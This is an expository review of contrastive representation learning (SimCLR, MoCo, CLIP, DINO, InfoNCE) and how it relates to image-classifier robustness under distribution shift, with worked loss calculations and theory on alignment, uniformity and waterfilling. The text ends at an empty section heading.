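# Contrastive learning and the robustness of image classifiers: what the features capture and how they generalise

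## How contrastive learning works and how robustness is measured

Contrastive learning is a family of methods for training a neural network by comparing examples. The network, called an encoder, turns each image into a vector, which is the image's representation. Training pulls the vectors of two matched inputs (a positive pair) together and pushes the vectors of unmatched inputs (negative pairs) apart. Matched inputs can be altered copies of one image, images with the same class label, or an image and its caption. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of making representations agree under small changes to an image back to 1992, and contrasting positive with negative pairs back to 2006.

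Many of these encoders are used in image classifiers, which tend to lose accuracy on images that differ from their training images. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. How much accuracy a classifier loses depends partly on which features its encoder captures. A classifier that recognises cows by their shape still works on a photograph of a cow on a beach, while one that relies on the surrounding grass may fail. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

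### Where the pairs come from

SimCLR, a method developed by Chen and colleagues, produces two views of each image in a training batch by random cropping, random colour distortion and blurring. The two views form a positive pair, and the views of all the other images in the batch serve as negatives. With a batch of 8,192 images, each view has one positive and 16,382 negatives.

Batches of that size need a lot of hardware. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which also uses two views of one image but takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from recent batches, so a batch of 256 images is enough. A second encoder computes the queued vectors. Its weights are a slow moving average of the main encoder's weights, keeping 99.9% of their old value at each step. Faster averages worked much worse, probably because vectors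 from a quickly changing encoder are hard to compare across batches.

If the images are labelled, the labels can be used to choose the positive pairs. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) treats all images of the same class in a batch as positives, so training pulls together the features of photographs of two different dogs as well as those of two crops of the same photograph.

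CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) learns from images paired with text. Its developers gathered 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. The developers first tried predicting the words of each caption, then switched to the easier task of matching texts to images, which made learning about four times more efficient. CLIP's only augmentation is a random crop, so most of the information about what should match comes from the captions.

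Self-distillation methods such as DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), use no explicit negatives. A student network learns to match a teacher network's output on other views of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Without negatives to push vectors apart, both networks could end up producing the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpening them with a low temperature.

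### The InfoNCE loss

Most of these contrastive methods share one loss function, InfoNCE, which got its name in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It treats training as a multiple-choice question. Given one input (the anchor) and a set of candidates, the encoder has to make the positive stand out from the negatives:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k}\exp(s_{k}/\tau)}$$

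Here $s_{+}$ is the similarity between the anchor and its positive, each $s_k$ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would assign to the positive, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

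For example, an anchor might have a positive with similarity 0.8 and two negatives with similarities 0.5 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents are 8, 5 and 1, the positive gets about 95% of the probability, and the loss is about 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponents shrink to 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2, the positive gets 56%, and the loss rises to about 0.59.

The temperature also decides which negatives matter. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, differentiated the loss with respect to each similarity and found that the total push on the negatives always equals the pull on the positive. The share of that push that falls on negative $j$ is

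$$r_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the negatives only. In the example, the negatives differ in similarity by 0.4. At temperature 0.1 that gap becomes a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, and at 0.5 it becomes a factor of only about 2.2.

| Temperature | Probability of the positive | Loss | Share of the push on the harder negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.05 | 98% |
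| 0.5 | 56% | 0.59 | 69% |

At a low temperature, nearly all of the loss's push therefore falls on the negatives that most resemble the anchor. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and Wang and Liu's networks learned nothing useful from that version of the loss. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss pushes every negative equally, and networks trained this way were much less accurate on later tasks than those trained with the ordinary loss.

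Between these extremes, the best temperature has to be found by experiment. Chen and colleagues compared several temperatures by training a simple classifier on the resulting representations. Accuracy on ImageNet was 59.7% at a temperature of 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. The encoder trained at 0.05 was better than the one trained at 0.1 at picking out the positive (90.5% against 87.8%), so success at the training task is a poor guide to the quality of the representation. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) also showed that an easy shared feature such as colour can be enough to solve that task. MoCo fixes the temperature at 0.07, whereas CLIP starts from that value and learns the temperature during training. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses several temperatures at once, with low ones to separate fine subclasses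 and higher ones for broad classes.

CLIP applies the loss in both directions, once with each image as the anchor and the captions as candidates and once the other way round, and averages the two. Supervised contrastive learning needs a larger change, because an anchor now has a whole set of positives $P$. Khosla and colleagues compute the loss for each positive and take the mean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{i} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i}\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}$$

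The denominator sums over everything in the batch except the anchor, so it includes the other positives. Averaging outside the logarithm, as here, gave 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.4% for averaging inside it.

### From encoder to classifier

In SimCLR, a small extra network called the projection head maps each representation to a second vector, and the loss compares these second vectors. Researchers discard the head after training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on the layer before the head were more than 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the head's output. They conjecture that the loss makes the head's output insensitive to whatever the augmentations change, and that some of this information is useful for later tasks. When they added rotation to the augmentations, a small network could recover the rotation angle 67.6% of the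 time from the layer before the head, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output, which is about chance level for four angles. CLIP uses only a linear map in this position, and its developers noticed no difference in training efficiency between that and a nonlinear head.

There are three common ways to turn the trained encoder into a classifier, and they can give quite different pictures of the same encoder.

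In a linear probe, the experimenter freezes the encoder, uses it to compute vectors for a set of labelled images, and trains a single linear layer to predict the labels from those vectors. Since that layer can only weight and add the entries of each vector, a high score means the classes were already close to linearly separable in the representation. With a linear probe, SimCLR's largest encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a fully supervised ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. But that encoder had about 375 million parameters, compared with 24 million for the ResNet-50. At equal size, SimCLR reached 69.3%.

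Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights using labelled images. It can work with few labels. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, SimCLR's largest encoder ranked the right class among its top five predictions 85.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a supervised ResNet-50 trained on the same labels.

Zero-shot classification needs a text encoder but no labelled images, so it is available for CLIP and not for SimCLR. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each description into a vector. The model predicts the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. In effect, the text vectors act as the weights of a linear classifier. CLIP's best model scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way. The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy, partly because bare class names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet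 has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Better wording, together with averaging over several descriptions, raised accuracy by almost 5 points on average across 36 datasets.

The choice among these procedures also affects robustness. When CLIP's developers fitted a linear classifier to its frozen features using ImageNet's training labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) reviews one remedy, which is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original zero-shot weights. A claim about CLIP's robustness is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which classifier was used with the encoder.

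### Different kinds of shift

Robustness also has several meanings. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified pictures from a different source, from synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing test images.

Synthetic corruptions are alterations such as noise, blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression. The usual test set is ImageNet-C, but its scores are easy to misread because papers summarise the results differently. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) averages accuracy over 19 corruptions at all severity levels, while *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports results for 15 corruptions at severity level 5.

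Adversarial perturbations are also synthetic, but an algorithm computes them to make a particular model misclassify an image. They can be very small. Taori and colleagues used two limits on how much each pixel could change, and the larger was 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Spurious-correlation tests measure how much a classifier relies on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not under the shift of interest. If nearly all the cows in the training set stand on grass, a test would compare accuracy on cows on grass with accuracy on cows elsewhere. The difference in accuracy measures reliance on the background, which an average over all the images could hide.

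Five test sets of natural shifts recur in the literature, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, describe them all:

- ImageNetV2: 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.
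- ImageNet-R: 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos.
- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes.
- ObjectNet: photographs of real objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, in 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 misclassified.

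None of these test sets isolates a single cause of failure. A model that does badly on ObjectNet may depend on backgrounds, or it may never have learned what a chair looks like from above. ImageNet-A is adversarial only in that its makers selected hard photographs; they did not alter the pixels.

Researchers disagree about how far success on one kind of shift carries over to another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where training on heavily distorted images cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The same kind of training hardly helped with photographs of shopfronts from a new country, where error rates roughly doubled for every method they tried. These results probably mean that distorting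 the training images helps when the shift changes texture and fine image statistics, as ImageNet-R does, but not when it changes what the objects look like.

CLIP shows the opposite split. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was largely confined to natural shifts. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust to them.

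Synthetic tests can still be informative about individual images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, used responses to synthetic corruption to predict which images 44 classifiers would get wrong after the images were re-photographed from a screen or a print. Checking the riskiest 20% of images caught 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture. Choosing the 20% by the classifier's confidence on the clean images instead caught 58% and 36%.

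### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so accuracy on a shifted test set is not enough to compare two models' robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. *CNS-Bench* (2025) similarly found that larger models were more robust on its tests, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

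Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed, corrects for this. The experimenter first takes a collection of ordinary models and fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy from in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ood}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{id}}(f))$$

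The fit converts each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, because the relation between the two accuracies is close to a straight line on that scale. For ImageNetV2, the fit has an $r^2$ of 1.00 to two decimal places.

On ImageNetV2, for example, Fang and colleagues report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP models about 6. The baseline on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet is then about 63%. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the raw accuracies, 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2, also gives 63%. A CLIP model with 75% on ImageNet gets about 69% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. A typical ImageNet model has an effective robustness of zero but is not robust, since it still loses about 12 points. Humans do about equally well on both test sets, so a model whose accuracy also stayed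 the same would have an effective robustness of about 12 points.

Positive effective robustness does not guarantee a better classifier. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of near-identical video frames. Among the ResNet-50s, however, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average, because it reduced overall accuracy so much. For this reason, they also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy an intervention produces.

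The baseline can fail as well. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select the images score close to chance, and stronger models improve steeply, so no single line fits. A more serious problem arises when the models being compared were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million images with text, and tested both groups on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ID test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC. This happened because each group had lower ID accuracy on the other group's data, which lowered its predicted OOD accuracy.

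Shi and colleagues propose predicting OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies together, which replaces the fitted line with a plane. In a parallel experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this correction reduced the effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models on the shifted test set CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6. The 6 points for CLIP on ImageNetV2 come from a baseline that uses ImageNet as the only ID test. Because CLIP's zero-shot classifier never trained on ImageNet's labelled set, that figure is open to the same objection. This is part of the dispute over why CLIP is robust.

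## What the contrastive loss rewards

With finitely many negatives, InfoNCE is hard to analyse because the loss for each anchor depends on which negatives are in the batch. The loss becomes simpler as the number of negatives grows, and *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) shows that its limit is the sum of two terms. One is low when the two views of an image have similar representations, and the other is low when the representations of different images are spread out.

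### Alignment and uniformity

Let $f(x)$ be the representation of a view $x$, scaled to length 1, so that every representation is a point on a sphere. For an anchor $x$, its positive $x^{+}$ and $M$ negatives, the loss is

$$-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_k^{-})/\tau}\Big)$$

As $M$ grows, the sum over the negatives grows in proportion to it. The positive's own term inside the logarithm can never exceed $e^{1/\tau}$, so it becomes negligible. The average over the negatives approaches an expectation over random images. Subtracting $\log M$, which does not depend on the encoder, leaves

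$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^{-}}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^{-})/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term measures alignment and is lowest exactly when both views in every positive pair have the same representation. The second measures uniformity and is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly, if some encoder can achieve this. The difference between the true loss and this limit shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

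*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the same limit as the gap between an encoder's loss and the lowest possible loss. This gap is the mean squared distance between paired views, divided by $2\tau$, plus a penalty for unevenness that is zero only when the features are spread perfectly evenly. At a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1, the mean squared distance is therefore multiplied by five.

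The alignment and uniformity terms conflict in practice. An encoder that maps every image to the same point is perfectly aligned, but its features cannot distinguish one image from another. On a dataset of N images, perfect alignment leaves at most N distinct points, which cannot cover a sphere evenly.

Wang and Isola tested whether alignment and uniformity matter for classification by training 306 encoders on STL-10, a small image dataset, with different mixtures of losses. The most accurate encoders scored well on both properties. They also continued training an encoder that had been trained at a poor temperature (2.5). Its accuracy fell when they optimised only alignment or only uniformity, and rose when they optimised both.

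They then replaced InfoNCE with direct measures of alignment and uniformity. This raised the best linear-probe accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% on STL-10, and from 72.8% to 74.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, the two performed almost equally (67.7% against 67.5%). So for images, alignment and uniformity seem to account for most of what InfoNCE does. The replacement worked less well for sentences, where accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.5% to 73.8%.

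An even spread over a sphere is only one possible target. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen and colleagues defined a generalised contrastive loss that can use any chosen distribution as the target. It adds an alignment term to a weighted term for the mismatch between the representations and that distribution. They tried a sphere, a cube and a Gaussian. To measure the mismatch, they projected the representations onto random directions, sorted the values along each direction, and compared them with sorted samples from the target.

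The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained for 800 epochs with batches of 1,024 images.

| Loss | Two-layer projection head | Three-layer projection head |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| InfoNCE with separately weighted terms | 70.1% | 70.8% |
| Alignment plus sphere | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Alignment plus cube | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Alignment plus Gaussian | 69.3% | 71.1% |

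The best and worst losses differ by 1.2 points with the shallower head and 0.5 points with the deeper one. A deep head can probably reshape the distribution on its own, so the target shape has little effect on the encoder beneath it.

None of these losses refers to what the images show. Alignment penalises any feature that differs between two views of an image, and uniformity favours any feature that differs between images. The shape of a dog's head can satisfy both, but so can the colour of the carpet under the dog, if the augmentations don't change colour.

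### The augmentation graph

Uniformity alone does not explain why images of the same class end up close together, because an even spread can put any two images next to each other. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) explain this closeness through the augmented views that images share.

They define a graph whose nodes are all the views of all possible images, including images that are in no dataset. The weight of the edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability that a random image $\bar{x}$ produces both:

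$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\big[\mathcal{A}(x|\bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x'|\bar{x})\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x|\bar{x})$ is the probability that augmenting $\bar{x}$ gives $x$. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of almost zero, because hardly any photograph could yield both. Two very different photographs of French bulldogs may not share a view either, but a chain of intermediate bulldog photographs can connect them. If this holds generally, each class consists of one or more well-connected clusters, with few edges between classes.

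Spectral clustering is a classical way to find such clusters. It takes the matrix of edge weights, divides each entry by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$ (where $w_x$ is the total weight at node $x$), and computes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each node's entries in those eigenvectors become its representation. The graph is far too large for anyone to do this directly, so HaoChen and colleagues looked for a loss that would train a network to do the same thing. They start from the squared error of approximating the matrix by products of representations:

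$$\sum_{x,x'}\Big(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\; f(x)\cdot f(x')\Big)^{2}$$

Expanding the square gives a constant, a term weighted by $w_{xx'}$ and a term weighted by $w_x w_{x'}$. The first weight is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair, and the second is the probability of drawing them as a negative pair. The sum is therefore a constant plus

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

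This is the spectral contrastive loss. Like InfoNCE, it raises the similarity of positive pairs, but it pushes the similarity of negative pairs towards zero. In the ideal case, the graph consists of $m$ disconnected clusters and the representation has $m$ dimensions. The minimiser then gives every view in a cluster the same vector and makes the vectors of different clusters perpendicular, so a linear probe can label each cluster correctly.

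Real graphs are messier, and the main theorem bounds the linear-probe error using two quantities. The first, $\alpha$, is the error of the best possible classifier that sees a single view, and it is small when augmentation rarely makes two classes look alike. The second, $\rho$, measures how well connected the clusters are. Any division of a graph of $m$ clusters into $m+1$ pieces leaves at least one piece with a fraction $\rho$ or more of its edge weight leading outside it. When the representation has more than $2m$ dimensions, the error is at most about $\alpha/\rho^{2}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Networks trained with the new loss matched or beat several standard methods on image datasets.

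### Why a low loss is not enough

The theorem depends on the augmentations and on how low the loss is, but not on the kind of network. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, argue that no theory of this form can explain why contrastive features are useful. (An inductive bias is a tendency of a network or training algorithm to favour some solutions over others.)

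If no two images share a view, an encoder that separates cats from dogs perfectly can have the same contrastive loss as one that mixes them at random. Shuffling the first encoder's outputs, so that each image and all its views receive another image's vector, produces the second encoder. Alignment is unchanged because the views of each image still agree, and uniformity is unchanged because the set of vectors is the same. But if the vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are images, a linear probe on the shuffled encoder does little better than guessing. Any guarantee based only on the loss has to cover both encoders, so it cannot promise much more than chance accuracy.

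In the graph of HaoChen and colleagues, if no two images share a view, each image forms its own disconnected cluster. The number of clusters then far exceeds the number of dimensions, so $\rho$ is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with strings of +1s and −1s in place of images. The first few entries determine the label, and augmentation shrinks all the others by a random factor. Shrinking never changes a sign, so an encoder can still recover the original string from any view, even though the augmentation looks helpful because it disturbs only the irrelevant entries.

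| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss but classifies almost perfectly, because it is too simple to use the signs of the irrelevant entries. For a version of this example, Saunshi and colleagues prove that a linear encoder's error goes to zero as its loss approaches the lowest value a linear encoder can reach.

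They also checked how far real augmentations overlap. They trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a new view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the graph theory than it may seem, because HaoChen and colleagues expected images in a real dataset to share almost no views. Their assumption is about overlap in the much larger population of possible images, which a test on 5,000 images cannot measure.

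A low contrastive loss does not guarantee accurate classification. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that no two images shared a view. They then compared a convolutional ResNet-18 with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which both process an image as a sequence of patches. The patch-based networks reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet did not use the added pixels and stayed accurate. With SimCLR's ordinary augmentations, all three networks behaved alike, but a deliberately altered training procedure still produced a ResNet with a low loss and poor accuracy. They measured the losses on images outside the training set, so overfitting does not explain the results.

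Later theories therefore account for the network as well as the loss. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This explains how a representation can be useful even when it has far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion about recovering the factors that generated the images. If the views vary only some of those factors, an encoder that distorts the factors can have a lower loss than one that preserves them.

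*Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adds the missing quantity to the bound, which is the distance between the average representation of an image's positives and the average representation of its class. The new bound on the classification loss is roughly the contrastive loss plus the mean of this distance over images, plus an allowance for finite data. The shuffled encoder has a low contrastive loss but a large distance, so the bound no longer guarantees good accuracy for it. But the distance depends on the classes, which are unknown when an encoder is trained without labels.

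### Optimal features for natural images

These results show that the network matters, but not which features a particular network will learn. Torralba and Weiss (2026) calculate those features for a simple case in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*. They wanted to explain why cropping, blurring and recolouring lead to useful features despite having little to do with recognising objects, and why training on images of pure noise can also work.

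They first simplify the loss by measuring similarity as squared distance, with an inverse temperature $t$, and fixing the total variance of the representations at 1 instead of fixing each vector's length. The sum over the negatives then amounts to placing a small Gaussian bump, with variance $\epsilon = 1/(2t)$, on every representation and adding the bumps up, which estimates how densely the representations are packed. For vectors of length 1, $\epsilon$ equals the temperature $\tau$.

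If the representations $y$ themselves follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, the smoothed distribution is also Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma_y + \epsilon I$. The loss then has an exact formula, up to a constant:

$$t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|y(Tx)-y(x)\|^{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(\Sigma_y+\epsilon I) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_y(\Sigma_y+\epsilon I)^{-1}\big)$$

The first term measures alignment, where $Tx$ is an augmented copy of $x$. The other two terms together measure uniformity, which now depends only on the covariance. For a fixed total variance, these two terms are lowest when the variance is the same in every direction. Equalising the variance in this way is called whitening.

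The Gaussian assumption seems reasonable in practice. When Torralba and Weiss trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss, the accuracies were nearly identical. The two losses can still differ on representations that are far from Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which all points lie on the coordinate axes, at equal distances on either side of the origin. The covariance of these points is white, but they occupy only $2d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space, and InfoNCE would penalise this unevenness.

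The second step finds the best final layer for a network whose earlier layers are fixed. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of those earlier layers. Two matrices describe how it varies:

- $\Sigma$, the covariance of $\phi(x)$ across the dataset.
- $B$, the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$, where $\delta = \phi(x) - \phi(Tx)$ is the change that augmentation causes.

The best final layer uses generalised eigenvectors, which are directions $v$ that satisfy $Bv = \lambda\Sigma v$. Here $\lambda$ is the variance of the change that augmentation causes along $v$, divided by the variance across the dataset along $v$. It is 0 for a feature that augmentation never changes. If augmentation scrambles a feature completely, $\lambda$ is 2, because the change is the difference between two independent values, which has twice the variance of one value.

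It remains to decide how much of the total variance each direction should receive. Torralba and Weiss call this amount the direction's power, $P_k$. The loss to minimise is proportional to

$$\sum_k \Big[\lambda_k P_k - \epsilon\log(P_k+\epsilon) - \epsilon\,\frac{P_k}{P_k+\epsilon}\Big]$$

with powers that are never negative and add up to 1. (Torralba and Weiss print the last coefficient as $\epsilon^2$, which does not match their algorithm.) The solution is a procedure called waterfilling, which engineers also use to divide power among communication channels. Every direction starts with no power. At each step, the algorithm adds a small amount to the direction with the lowest score:

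$$c_k = \lambda_k - \frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon} - \Big(\frac{\epsilon}{P_k+\epsilon}\Big)^{2}$$

Each direction's score is the slope of the loss with respect to the power in that direction, so extra power reduces the loss most in the direction with the lowest score. A direction's score rises as it receives power, so another direction eventually has the lowest score.

Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and there are three directions, with ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 2. Before any direction has power, both fractions in the formula equal 1, so the scores start at −1.9, −1.5 and 0. The first direction receives all the power until it has about 0.016 of it, when its score reaches −1.5. The first two directions then share the rest, and when the power runs out they have about 0.83 and 0.17, with both scores at about −0.02. The third direction never receives any power because its score stays at 0.

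| Ratio $\lambda$ | Starting score | Power at $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Power at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Power at $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |

Solving the same example for other values of $\epsilon$ shows that a lower temperature concentrates power on the most stable direction. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, even the scrambled direction gets a little power, but at the other two values it gets none. The calculation does not use class labels, so if augmentation scrambles the feature that distinguishes two species of bird, that feature gets little or no power, however useful it would be to a classifier.

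### From waterfilling to sinusoids

The third step applies this to photographs. Any image is a sum of sinusoids (wave patterns) with different frequencies and orientations, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each. Torralba and Weiss assume that the image statistics are stationary, meaning that the relation between two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them but not on where they are in the image. In large stationary images, the strengths of different frequencies are almost independent, so $\Sigma$ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal.

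The augmentations in this part of the theory are shifts that wrap around the edges, added noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and blur. Each acts on every frequency separately, so $B$ is diagonal too. The generalised eigenvectors are then single frequencies, and waterfilling sets how much power each one gets.

A very simple convolutional network can do this. Its filters are sinusoids, and each responds to one frequency. The network squares the responses, averages them over the whole image to discard position, and rescales the averages in a final linear layer.

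Two effects make the network most sensitive to the middle frequencies. First, natural images have much less power at high frequencies than at low ones, so added noise swamps the highest frequencies. Their ratios are therefore large, and the encoder ignores them. Second, frequencies with similar ratios should have similar variance in the representation, so the encoder amplifies the weaker frequencies among those it keeps. Torralba and Weiss call the combination partial whitening.

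The networks used to test the predictions had a single convolutional layer of 256 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, and a 32-dimensional output. They were trained on six synthetic datasets of fractal noise and "dead leaves" (overlapping shapes of random size and colour), and three real ones: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most of the images were greyscale, and the two views were shifted crops of the same size. The filters became sinusoids on all nine datasets. Most other simple augmentations gave sinusoids or sums of a few sinusoids, as did training with the ordinary InfoNCE loss.

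Torralba and Weiss measured how useful the features were by classifying CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours in the representation. Contrastively trained features did considerably better than random filters. They also built a representation without contrastive training, by projecting each image onto the 32 directions in which the pixels vary most and partially whitening the result. Its accuracy was 47%, about the same as that of the trained networks with most augmentations. Whitening therefore accounts for most of the gain in these networks, and learned invariance to the augmentations adds little.

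The exception was the set of augmentations that Khosla and colleagues used for supervised contrastive learning, which combines horizontal flips, crops of varying size and shape, and stronger colour changes. With these augmentations, the filters became localised, responding to a small patch instead of a wave across the whole filter, and accuracy rose above that of whitening. The exception matters because practical systems use augmentations of this kind, but the theory does not yet explain what the localised filters add.

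The networks are also much simpler than practical ones. A ResNet-50 in Chen and colleagues' experiments reached about 94% on CIFAR-10, although with a linear probe instead of nearest neighbours. Partial whitening therefore explains what a first layer can gain from contrastive training better than it explains how a deep network recognises objects. The assumption of stationary statistics may matter less. Torralba and Weiss also trained on CelebA, which contains centred photographs of faces whose statistics vary strongly with position, and still found sinusoids, probably because averaging over the image prevents the network from using position.

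A more basic difficulty is that the loss has many equally good optima. When there is no added noise and the blur removes every frequency above a cutoff but leaves the rest unchanged, any set of frequencies below the cutoff is optimal once the network whitens it. Rotating an optimal representation gives another optimal one. The solution the network reaches therefore depends on the training process. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the filters moved to higher frequencies during training. The loss kept falling, but accuracy peaked at around 100 epochs and then declined.

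## Which image properties the choice of pairs keeps or discards

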